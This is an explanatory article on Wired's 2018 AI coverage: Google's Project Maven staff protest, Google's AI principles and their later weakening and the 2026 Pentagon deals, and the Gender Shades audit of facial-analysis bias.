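# Wired's AI coverage in 2018: Project Maven, Google's AI principles and the techlash

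## Wired, the techlash and the Google protest over Project Maven

Wired is an American technology magazine and website published by Condé Nast. Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe founded it in San Francisco in 1993. Wired's 2018 coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) included a staff revolt at Google over work for the Pentagon, the AI rules Google issued in response, and research showing that face-analysis software worked worst on darker-skinned women. These stories bear on whether the press that year treated AI mainly as a source of present harms or as a threat to human survival.

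Wired's 2018 AI stories appeared during the "techlash", the turn of press, public and political opinion against large technology companies in the late 2010s. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), a Fortune article based on interviews with 32 current and former employees, lists what had soured people on the industry: election interference, toxic social media, breaches of privacy and addiction to technology. The list does not include AI, and the distrust began before the AI stories of 2018.

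Wired had a reputation for admiring the tech industry. Then, late in 2017, it ran an article with the subtitle "Silicon Valley Techies Still Think They're the Good Guys. They're Not." According to the article, startup culture now felt "ugly and rotten". Liu (2018) quoted the article a few weeks later in *Silicon Inquiry* and asked how "even traditionally techno-evangelist publications like WIRED" had become so critical. Liu, a former Google intern and startup founder, had left the industry in disgust and wanted its workers to organise, so this is the view of one reader with a cause. But some Google employees evidently saw the magazine in a similar way. In January 2018 the engineer Liz Fong-Jones and 14 other current and former staff told Wired that colleagues had leaked their internal posts to right-wing sites and that harassment had followed. According to Kowitt, going to the press without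 permission broke a taboo at Google. Wired had already heard from Google's dissenters when the Pentagon contract became public.

### What Maven did with drone video

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to analyse military imagery. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set it up in April 2017. The military's drones, about 1,100 in all, recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) described the first phase as an attempt to automate part of this viewing. The software sorted objects in the footage into classes such as cars, buildings and people, so that analysts could go straight to whatever looked interesting.

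A Google planning document named three functions: detection, which finds and locates objects in the frame; classification, which labels them; and limited tracking, which follows an object from one frame to the next. A person then looks at what the software has flagged. None of these steps fires a weapon, but a flagged vehicle can become a target, and much of the later argument was about that next step.

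Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 on an 18-month contract through ECS Federal, a Virginia staffing company, which kept Google's part out of public view. Google contributed deep learning (software that learns to recognise patterns from many examples) and engineers to adapt it, and worked with the military on the user interface. The planning document, which comes from The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), also gives a schedule. A Google team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product, and those analysts were to start testing it in June 2018. Google's own product had therefore probably not reached its main user trials when the protest peaked in April and May.

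### The revolt

In emails from September 2017, Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's chief scientist, called the subject "red meat to the media" and worried about a story that Google was "secretly building AI weapons". Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, warned that the news would get out eventually and asked whether it would be better to release it on Google's own terms, but Google announced nothing.

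The first objections came from several senior Google engineers, who took their concerns to management before most of the company knew about Maven. Early in 2018, another group of engineers, in the cloud division, refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed this feature for sensitive military contracts. Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine". Current and former employees credited them with setting off the larger protest, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018).

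Most staff outside the cloud division learned of Maven only in February, five months after the signing, when an employee posted about it on an internal network. An account on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group, identifies the employee as Fong-Jones. A letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began to circulate the same month.

The story became public on 6 March, when Conger and Cameron (2018) reported in Gizmodo's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that the contract had angered some employees, while others thought it raised ethical questions about how people develop and use machine learning. At a company-wide meeting that month, an employee who had left a Defense Department job to avoid working on military technology asked how to tell management that the contract was not acceptable. Google co-founder Sergey Brin replied that being able to ask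 the question there was itself a powerful voice, but his answer did not satisfy many people.

On 4 April, Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in the New York Times article *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, dozens of them from senior engineers. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," the signatories wrote. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and to adopt, publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

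Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, tried to calm staff at a meeting the following week. According to *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018), she apologised for signing the contract before Google had ethical guidelines to judge it by, and promised to take on no more such work without them.

The number of signatures had passed 4,000 by the second half of May, and Kowitt, a year later, put the eventual figure at nearly 5,000. On 14 May, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. According to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018), their reasons ranged from the ethics of the work to management's lack of openness about it. Outside the company, more than 700 academics signed their own letter.

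Greene had told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. On 31 May The Intercept published the September emails, in which Black valued the whole deal at $25 to $30 million, with $15 million of it going to Google over 18 months. Black added, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." The Intercept took this to be revenue that Google expected. It seems more likely to mean the Pentagon's total spending on Maven, since the programme's entire funding for 2018 was $131 million (Simonite, 2018, *Pentagon Will Expand AI Project Prompting Protests at Google*). On either reading $9 million was too low, as Greene conceded in an internal email on 8 June, without giving the right number.

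By then Google had backed down. On Friday 1 June Greene told cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). This met the letter's first demand late and only in part, since the work continued for another nine months. It did not meet the second. People who knew of the decision told The Intercept that Google had not promised to avoid other military AI contracts, and the rules it published on 7 June excluded weapons but not military customers.

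### Why the protest had leverage

Four thousand signatures is a lot, but it was only about 5% of Google's full-time staff. How did they get their way?

In *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, Tarnoff attributes the employees' power mainly to the labour market. Software engineers were expensive to hire and train, and they could easily find another job. Managers at the top companies therefore feared low morale almost as much as a strike, and employees could do damage just by making their unhappiness known. Tarnoff supports the movement and has a theory of class to defend, but the economic point does not depend on that theory. The letter-writers also made it when they brought up competition for talent.

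Google had also given its staff unusually good tools for organising: thousands of internal mailing lists, an internal social network and a site for making jokes about the company. The organisers used all of these. They made sure somebody asked about Maven at every weekly company meeting, and they kept a count of the people who quit.

Greene's email of 8 June is good evidence of the effect of leaks because it comes from management. Greene wrote that in the past management would have corrected the $9 million figure sooner, but this time it expected the correction itself to leak and start another "press cycle". Fear of leaks had left a false figure uncorrected, which made staff trust management less.

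Pichai played all this down. "We don't run the company by referendum," he told a New York Times conference later that year, adding that the opinions that had counted were those of people building AI. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the people whose departure would have hurt Google most were its top AI researchers, and Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, reported that many of them were among the worried.

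The Group of Nine may have done Google more harm than the petition did. In October 2018 the company dropped its bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, Google said it withdrew because it lacked some of the security clearances and could not be sure that the work would fit its new AI principles. Bloomberg had warned in June that Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI without the air gap.

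A later dispute suggests that the success of the Maven protest depended heavily on the conditions of 2018. In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. About 600 employees, later around 1,000, signed a letter against the agreement, but Google did not change its decision. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since shut down many of its mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened the staff's position. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) also points out that this time OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that it was doing nothing unusual.

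### The argument over the contract

Google defended its work in March, when a spokesperson said the software picked out images for a person to check and was "for non-offensive uses only". The company described the contract as a test on unclassified images. In *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google*, Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi (2018) set out a broader case that better analysis of drone video could spare civilians by helping operators recognise the people they were looking for, that the Pentagon would go on adopting AI whether or not Google helped, and that China was already investing heavily in AI for defence.

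Greene argued the company's side against Meredith Whittaker, a Google researcher and a leader of the protest, in a staff debate that also included Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet. They held it three times in one day so offices around the world could watch. Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018) quotes the Times's summary, in which Greene insisted that Maven was not using AI for offensive purposes and Whittaker answered that limits on its eventual use would be hard to set.

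Whittaker had the stronger argument. Wakabayashi and Shane pointed out that some drone crews rely on this kind of analysis to choose human targets. Whether a flagged image is "offensive" therefore depends on how people use it afterwards, which Google did not control. By March 2018 the Pentagon had announced that analysts were using Maven for drone strikes against the Islamic State group (ISIS).

The claim that the Pentagon would carry on regardless turned out to be true, but it is a weaker objection than it sounds because the letter also made a moral argument. The signatories wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," and a person can hold that view while expecting somebody else to take the contract.

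Nobody outside the military could check the claim that Maven would reduce civilian harm in 2018, and the evidence since then is discouraging but thin. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017, and found no sign that the software had reduced it. This is not enough to blame the software, because the military still classifies which strikes Maven assisted, and the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

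Shabibi also describes one case, drawing on a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. During the 2019 raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, an olive-press worker called Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were civilians on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection gave the commander no information about who was inside.

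### What Wired added

Outlets other than Wired broke the main news. Gizmodo revealed the contract, the resignations and Google's decision not to renew. The New York Times published the letter, and The Intercept obtained the emails.

Simonite's story of 29 May looked instead at the programme itself. While Google's managers argued with their staff, Maven's algorithms were already helping the military pick out possible ISIS targets in drone video. The broad fact had been public since March, but two people familiar with the project told Simonite that a company other than Google had built the systems in use overseas. Neither Google nor the Pentagon would say exactly what Google did. The story also reported that Maven's funding had roughly doubled, that the programme was expanding into work such as searching captured hard drives, and that the Pentagon might use it as the model for a new AI centre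 serving the whole military. These details gave readers reason to doubt that Maven's future depended on Google, three days before the company withdrew.

Wired also quoted Google employees. The notes to its May podcast, *The Line Between Big Tech and Defense Work*, quote an engineer on the dozen who had resigned: "There are a bunch more waiting for job offers (like me)". If the engineer was right, more people wanted to leave than the number of resignations suggested. Nitasha Tiku, a Wired reporter, wrote that Maven's opponents "were organized in a way that Google hadn't really seen before", and Tarnoff relies on that judgement to explain why they won.

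Wired then covered protests at other companies. Within about three weeks of Google's decision, employees at three of them had written open letters. Microsoft staff objected to a $19.4 million cloud contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Amazon staff wanted the company to cut ties with the same agency and stop selling facial recognition to the police, and Salesforce staff opposed a contract with Customs and Border Protection. Other outlets reported some of these letters first. Wired treated them as a single movement, and its notes to *Why Tech Worker Dissent Is Going Viral* describe that movement as "short, fast, and surprisingly public".

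By the end of the year, Wired was describing all this as a labour story. In November, more than 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Stephanie Parker, one of the organisers, told Tiku that cafeteria workers and security guards demanding better treatment had been an inspiration. Wired called its look back at 2018 *The Year Tech Workers Realized They Were Workers*. In that article, AI is one of several products that employees did not want to sell to the government, along with ordinary cloud computing.

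### Maven after Google

Google did not withdraw from Project Maven completely. In March 2019 Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff in an email that another technology company would take over the work and would run some of it on Google's standard cloud service. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, could not identify the new contractor or establish which tasks would stay on Google's servers.

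The data-analysis company Palantir became the programme's best-known contractor. Besides labelling drone video, its Maven Smart System combines feeds from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on one screen and speeds up the choice of targets. A five-year contract in May 2024 was meant to bring the system to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands, according to Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*.

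Use of Maven has grown much faster since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make the system a formal, permanent programme.

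On the first day of that war, US missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a strongly partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation into the strike. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. That list of causes doesn't fully support the newsletter's headline. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI", so outsiders cannot yet check either account.

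## Google's AI principles and what became of them

Sundar Pichai published the AI principles on Google's blog on 7 June 2018, six days after cloud staff learned that the Maven contract would end. He called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

The document opens with seven objectives. Google wanted its AI to benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go only to uses that fit the other principles. Few people would object to any of these. The dispute was about the next part, a list of four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

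- technologies likely to cause "overall harm" (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks)
- weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or "directly facilitate" injury
- technologies for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with "widely accepted principles" of international law and human rights

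Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The same day, Diane Greene wrote to Google Cloud's customers that AI allowed unprecedented uses, so Google had seen the need for a set of principles "at the start of considering the contract" for Maven. This is an odd defence, because if Google saw the need that early, it signed the contract anyway and published the rules nine months later, after thousands of employees had objected. Greene also conceded that Google could not control everything customers did with its technology, which seems to have affected the wording of the principles. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the promise to "work to limit" harmful applications was less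 explicit than Google's earlier guidelines, and that the company gave this lack of control as the reason.

### Who interprets the qualifying words?

Every item on the list contains a phrase open to interpretation. A technology with several uses can fall outside the weapons exclusion if injuring people is not the "principal" one, and Kelleher found it unclear which weapons that left. "Internationally accepted norms" is even vaguer. The digital rights group EFF (2018) wanted Google to say that it meant the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, a set of human rights standards for surveillance, and not just what governments commonly do. Many countries spy on the citizens of almost every other country, so a norm based on common practice would permit a great deal. EFF also pointed out that nobody had settled how many of the key principles of international law apply to AI. Abdul Rahim (2018),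 in *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google's new principles*, asked on behalf of Amnesty International who decides what is "widely accepted".

Pichai's post did not say who would apply the principles, but in practice Google did so itself. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes three levels of review. A "responsible innovation team" of researchers, ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists handled daily assessments, senior experts from across Google's parent company Alphabet advised on particular cases, and senior executives decided the hardest ones. EFF had warned on the day Pichai's post was published that without independent review the public would have to rely on "internal, secret processes".

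The reviews affected some decisions. Google said it had reviewed hundreds of projects in the first year, and it described three. In one, a research group had built a system that could learn to imitate a new voice from relatively little data. Reviewers let the group publish its paper, but Google decided not to release the code or the models because of the risk of fraud and other misuse. The other two concerned a marketplace for machine-learning models and gender bias in Google Translate. None of the three involved a military customer, so they don't show how the reviewers would have interpreted the weapons exclusion.

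### Applying the rules to drone video

Google's job on Project Maven was roughly to develop a program that could scan drone footage, draw a box around an object such as a pickup truck, label it "vehicle" and follow it from frame to frame for an analyst to review. Do Google's AI principles allow this work?

Whether the overall-harm exclusion applies depends on what Google believes. A wrong label could contribute to a wrongful strike, which is surely a material risk of harm, so Google would have to weigh it against benefits such as sparing bystanders. Greene had already written that "saving lives was the overarching intent" of the Maven contract. Google would not have to show evidence for its belief or persuade anyone outside the company.

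The weapons exclusion settles some cases. If the program steered a missile onto the truck, its principal purpose would be to injure people, and Google could not build it. The answer is much less clear when an analyst reviews the program's output before any strike. Google could argue that the program's purpose is to sort video and that it does not "directly" facilitate injury, because people decide whether to strike. But the exclusion also covers "implementation", which presumably means how customers use the technology, and the military was already using Maven to pick out possible ISIS targets. If most of the labelled footage was used to plan strikes, the exclusion would arguably apply. Google would need to know how much of the footage was used that way, which the military keeps secret.

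Watching people from a drone is surveillance, so the surveillance exclusion could apply, but only if the surveillance violates an accepted norm. Google can hardly violate a norm that countries have not agreed on. Peter Asaro, a professor at the New School in New York who organised the academics' letter against Maven, said that the norms for drone surveillance are "contested and debated", according to Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*.

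Project Maven would most easily avoid the exclusion on international law, which covers only technologies with an unlawful purpose. Abdul Rahim cited credible allegations of unlawful killings in the US drone program. But Google could reply that the software's purpose, sorting video, is lawful, and that an unlawful strike is a misuse of it.

Google also listed four factors for judging technologies with several uses: how close the technology is to a harmful use, how unique it is, how widely it will be used, and whether Google is supplying a general tool or building something custom. Two of these count against the drone program, since its technology is easy to adapt for targeting and Google's engineers were tailoring it to the customer. But Google promised only to evaluate uses "in light of" the factors, and no combination of them rules out a use.

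Abdul Rahim argued that if Maven broke the principles, Google had no excuse for waiting until 2019 to leave, and if it didn't, the principles must have "fundamental loopholes". Greene wrote in her post that the company would honour the contract and complete it in a way "consistent with our AI principles", which suggests that Google thought at least the remaining work didn't break them.

The employees' letter had asked for a simpler rule, that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Software that helps an army find targets is warfare technology on almost any reading, so this rule would have settled the Maven case without a debate about the software's principal purpose. Other cases would have been harder, such as a payroll system for soldiers. Google did publish a policy, as the signatories wanted, but it left out contractors and left enforcement to Google.

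Some critics still welcomed the weapons pledge. Asaro called it "really strong", according to Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*, but thought the surveillance clause left too much wiggle room. "Who and what dictates the norm?" Asaro asked. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, also welcomed the pledge, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). Their praise makes sense for autonomous weapons, because a machine that selects and attacks people by itself clearly falls under the weapons exclusion, but it is harder to justify for the kind of image analysis that had started the protest.

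Castelino's headline mentions only what Google gave up. Wired's *Google Sets Limits on Its Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also mentions the continued military business, as its headline ends with "but Allows Defense Work".

### JEDI and the ethics council

Google withdrew from the JEDI cloud contract four months later, saying it "couldn't be assured" that the work would comply with its principles, according to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. The worry was reasonable, since a customer can run almost anything on a general cloud service. GeekWire had predicted in June that the principles would rule Google out if the Pentagon insisted on a single supplier for a system that would also serve troops in battle.

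It is hard to tell how much the principles influenced Google's decision to withdraw from bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. Google also lacked some security clearances and disliked the plan to give the whole contract to one company. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, noted that the announcement came only four days before bids were due. If Google expected to lose, it gave up very little by withdrawing on principle. Detrick also reported that some people asked why the principles ruled out JEDI when Google was still working on Dragonfly, a search engine censored to Chinese government rules. The military took the withdrawal seriously, though. Robert Work, who had set up Project Maven, called relations between Google and the Defense Department "quite fraught", according to Wagner (2018), in *Google announces withdrawal from DoD’s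 JEDI cloud contract*.

Google's one public attempt to bring outsiders into its review process lasted nine days. On 26 March 2019 the company announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote that the council would meet four times that year and consider hard cases under the principles, such as facial recognition.

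One member of the council quit within days. Thousands of employees then demanded the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over past comments they considered anti-trans and anti-immigrant, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. MIT Technology Review reported that the appointment of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, was also contentious because of the Maven protest. Google dissolved the council on 4 April and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

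Employee pressure had helped produce the principles, but it also ended the council that might have given outsiders some say in how Google applied them. The loss was probably small, because Google wanted the members' perspectives "to inform" its work and did not offer them a veto.

### Renewed military ties

In November 2021 Wired published Simonite's article "3 Years After the Project Maven Uproar, Google Cozies to the Pentagon". The Office of Senator Markey (2025) cited it in a letter to Pichai.

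Google and Amazon had also signed Project Nimbus that year, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to Israel's public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred the companies from denying service to particular government entities. That term fits badly with the 2018 principles, because a supplier that cannot turn away a customer has given up its main way of preventing a forbidden use. Breese also quotes Google as saying that the work is "not directed at" secret or especially sensitive military tasks involving weapons or spying. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes the same contract as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and its top weapons manufacturers. Both descriptions could be accurate if the tools are general-purpose, which is why the "principal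 purpose" test was so hard to apply to cloud services.

### The 2025 revision

Google dropped the list of excluded applications on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that the G7 and other bodies had published common frameworks that companies could follow. They also argued that democracies should lead the global competition in AI, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

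The first two reasons explain why Google might want to update its principles, but not why it would drop a promise about weapons. The argument about competition does explain that, and it resembles the case for Maven in 2018, when Google's defenders pointed to China's investment in military AI.

The revised text of Google's *Our AI Principles* has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google promises to develop AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks, and to use "appropriate human oversight" to keep its work in line with international law and human rights. The 2018 document already contained a similar weighing test and a reference to international law, but Google no longer names weapons or surveillance as things it will refuse to build. In the drone example, Google would now consider benefits,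 risks and oversight even when deciding whether to build the program that steers a missile onto the truck.

The announcement did not mention the removal. Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch wrote to Pichai on 19 February to complain about this, and said the new language gave no guidelines on what Google would or would not develop. They asked whether the company was already building anything that could count as a weapon, and whether it would consult workers and affected communities before starting work that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

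Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) also accused the company of backtracking. Wired's headline was "Google Lifts a Ban on Using Its AI for Weapons and Surveillance", and the privacy group EPIC relied on Wired's report when it criticized Google in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier, although the timing alone does not establish a motive.

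### The classified contract of 2026

The revised principles leave room for the Gemini agreement of April 2026, which lets the military use the models for "any lawful purpose". Beatrice Nolan of Fortune reported that, under the contract, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts said the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Fortune that Google must also remove technical safeguards that block anything lawful the government wants to do.

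Refusing the Pentagon had become riskier for Google than it was in 2018. When its rival Anthropic rejected similar terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and defence contractors to stop using its products. On 1 May the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced that eight companies, including Google, had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks.

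The staff who opposed the deal made a different argument from the signatories of 2018. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Their main point, The Next Web reported, was that the only sure protection against harmful uses was to refuse classified work altogether, because classified networks are cut off from the internet and such uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". If they are right, restoring the 2018 exclusions would not be enough, because Google could not check whether its customer respected them.

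Several employees have left since. Collins (2026) reported in June, in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, that a Google director had resigned over the Pentagon contracts. In July, the DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, who had campaigned internally against the agreement, published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. In Turner's account, Hassabis insists after the signing that the AI principles "haven't changed". Their wording may not have changed since February 2025, but Google had already removed the weapons exclusion by then.

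Two more DeepMind employees, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Google responded that it reviews public-sector contracts under its acceptable use policy and AI principles, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I Feel Ashamed of My Work"; 王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and to know little about them.

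Google's reviewers are still insiders. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a DeepMind forum, which approves new models, and a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors, which advises on long-term risks. Outside organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute get early access to test some models, but testing a model for dangerous abilities is different from judging a contract.

Liguori spoke publicly despite a contract that, by her account, forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. According to Breese, Liguori's challenge helped force the company to reverse its policy of gagging former staff.

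## Gender Shades and the dispute over facial recognition

Four months before Google promised to avoid "unfair bias", Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) published *Gender Shades*, which measured such bias in three commercial services that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. The services misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The project began in 2016 as the master's thesis of Joy Buolamwini, a student at the MIT Media Lab who had struggled with face-detection systems.

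This kind of software does facial analysis, guessing an attribute of a face without identifying the person. Facial recognition compares faces to verify or find a person's identity. Much of the later dispute was about whether anything could be inferred about facial recognition from bad results in facial analysis.

### From skin type to error rates

Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and skin colour varies widely within a category. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. They grouped its six types into "lighter" (I to III) and "darker" (IV to VI). Because they were judging skin type from photographs, this grouping meant that an error of one step usually didn't put a face in the wrong group. But the scale separates darker skin only coarsely, since three of its types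 can apply to people perceived as white.

Gender Shades first applied the scale to two image sets that researchers already used for testing. The US government had released one of them, IJB-A, as a geographically diverse collection, yet 79.6% of its 500 people were lighter-skinned. In Adience, which was used to test guesses of age and gender, 86.2% were lighter-skinned. IJB-A contained only 22 darker-skinned women, so a developer who tested software on it would learn very little about how well the software worked for darker-skinned women.

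Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set of faces from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures whose photographs are easy to obtain, and these countries had many women in parliament. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, and the researchers inferred gender from names, titles and appearance. They used only two genders because the services did, and acknowledged that this left out transgender people.

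In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. Google had no public gender classifier to test. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, but they treated Microsoft's service no more leniently than the others. The table gives the percentage of each group that each service misclassified.

| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
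|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

For darker-skinned women, the error rates of the IBM and Face++ services were closer to the 50% expected from a coin toss than to their error rates for lighter-skinned men. The Face++ row also shows why the researchers looked at skin type and gender together. Face++ did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, so a test using only men would have missed the problem with skin type.

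### How an average hides the problem

Suppose a company tests its software on 1,000 photographs, 50 of them of darker-skinned women. The software misclassifies 34.7% of those 50, or about 17, and 2% of the other 950, or 19. That makes about 36 errors, or 3.6%, so the company can truthfully advertise software that is more than 96% accurate.

If the company instead tests the same software on 1,000 photographs, 250 of them of darker-skinned women, it gets about 87 of those wrong, plus 15 of the other 750, for a total error rate of about 10.2%. If *p* is the share of darker-skinned women in the test, the total error rate is 0.347*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*), so the choice of photographs largely determines the result. The 5% share in the first test is plausible, since darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A.

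### Was it the skin or the photographs?

The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, with less variation in pose, so poor photography might have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, whose parliament had consistent, high-resolution portraits of both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned members. The pattern held there too, with Microsoft's service misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else. The South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so zero errors among them is weak evidence. But it had more than 150 darker-skinned women, and all three services did badly on them.

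This does not show that skin colour itself caused the errors. The researchers suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the photographs used to train the software. Later in 2018, *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* examined how different features affected the guesses. It concluded that skin type had a minimal effect, according to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020). If that is right, better lighting would not be enough to fix the problem, and developers would need more varied training photographs.

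### The companies fix some of it

The three companies received the paper in December 2017, before publication, and IBM released a new version of its service 66 days later. IBM reported that the new version misclassified 3.46% of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini tested the service again in August 2018 with Deborah Raji, they found an error rate of 16.97% for the same group.

The two figures differ so much because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. In the original test, its software's scores were close to the maximum for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 75% for darker-skinned women. Excluding the lower-scoring answers would therefore tend to remove the women who were difficult for the software to classify and make it look more accurate.

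The August test still showed large improvements. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft had cut the gap in error rates between its best and worst groups from 20.8 points to 1.5. The speed of these repairs is evidence against the idea that darker faces are inherently too difficult for cameras and software.

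Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first study had left out. Amazon's software got 31.4% of darker-skinned women wrong and Kairos's got 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. Being named in public plausibly explains why the companies in the first study did better, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. But nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017, so it is impossible to say how much either had improved in the meantime. Kairos said that in October, after the August test, it had released a new algorithm inspired by the research, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*.

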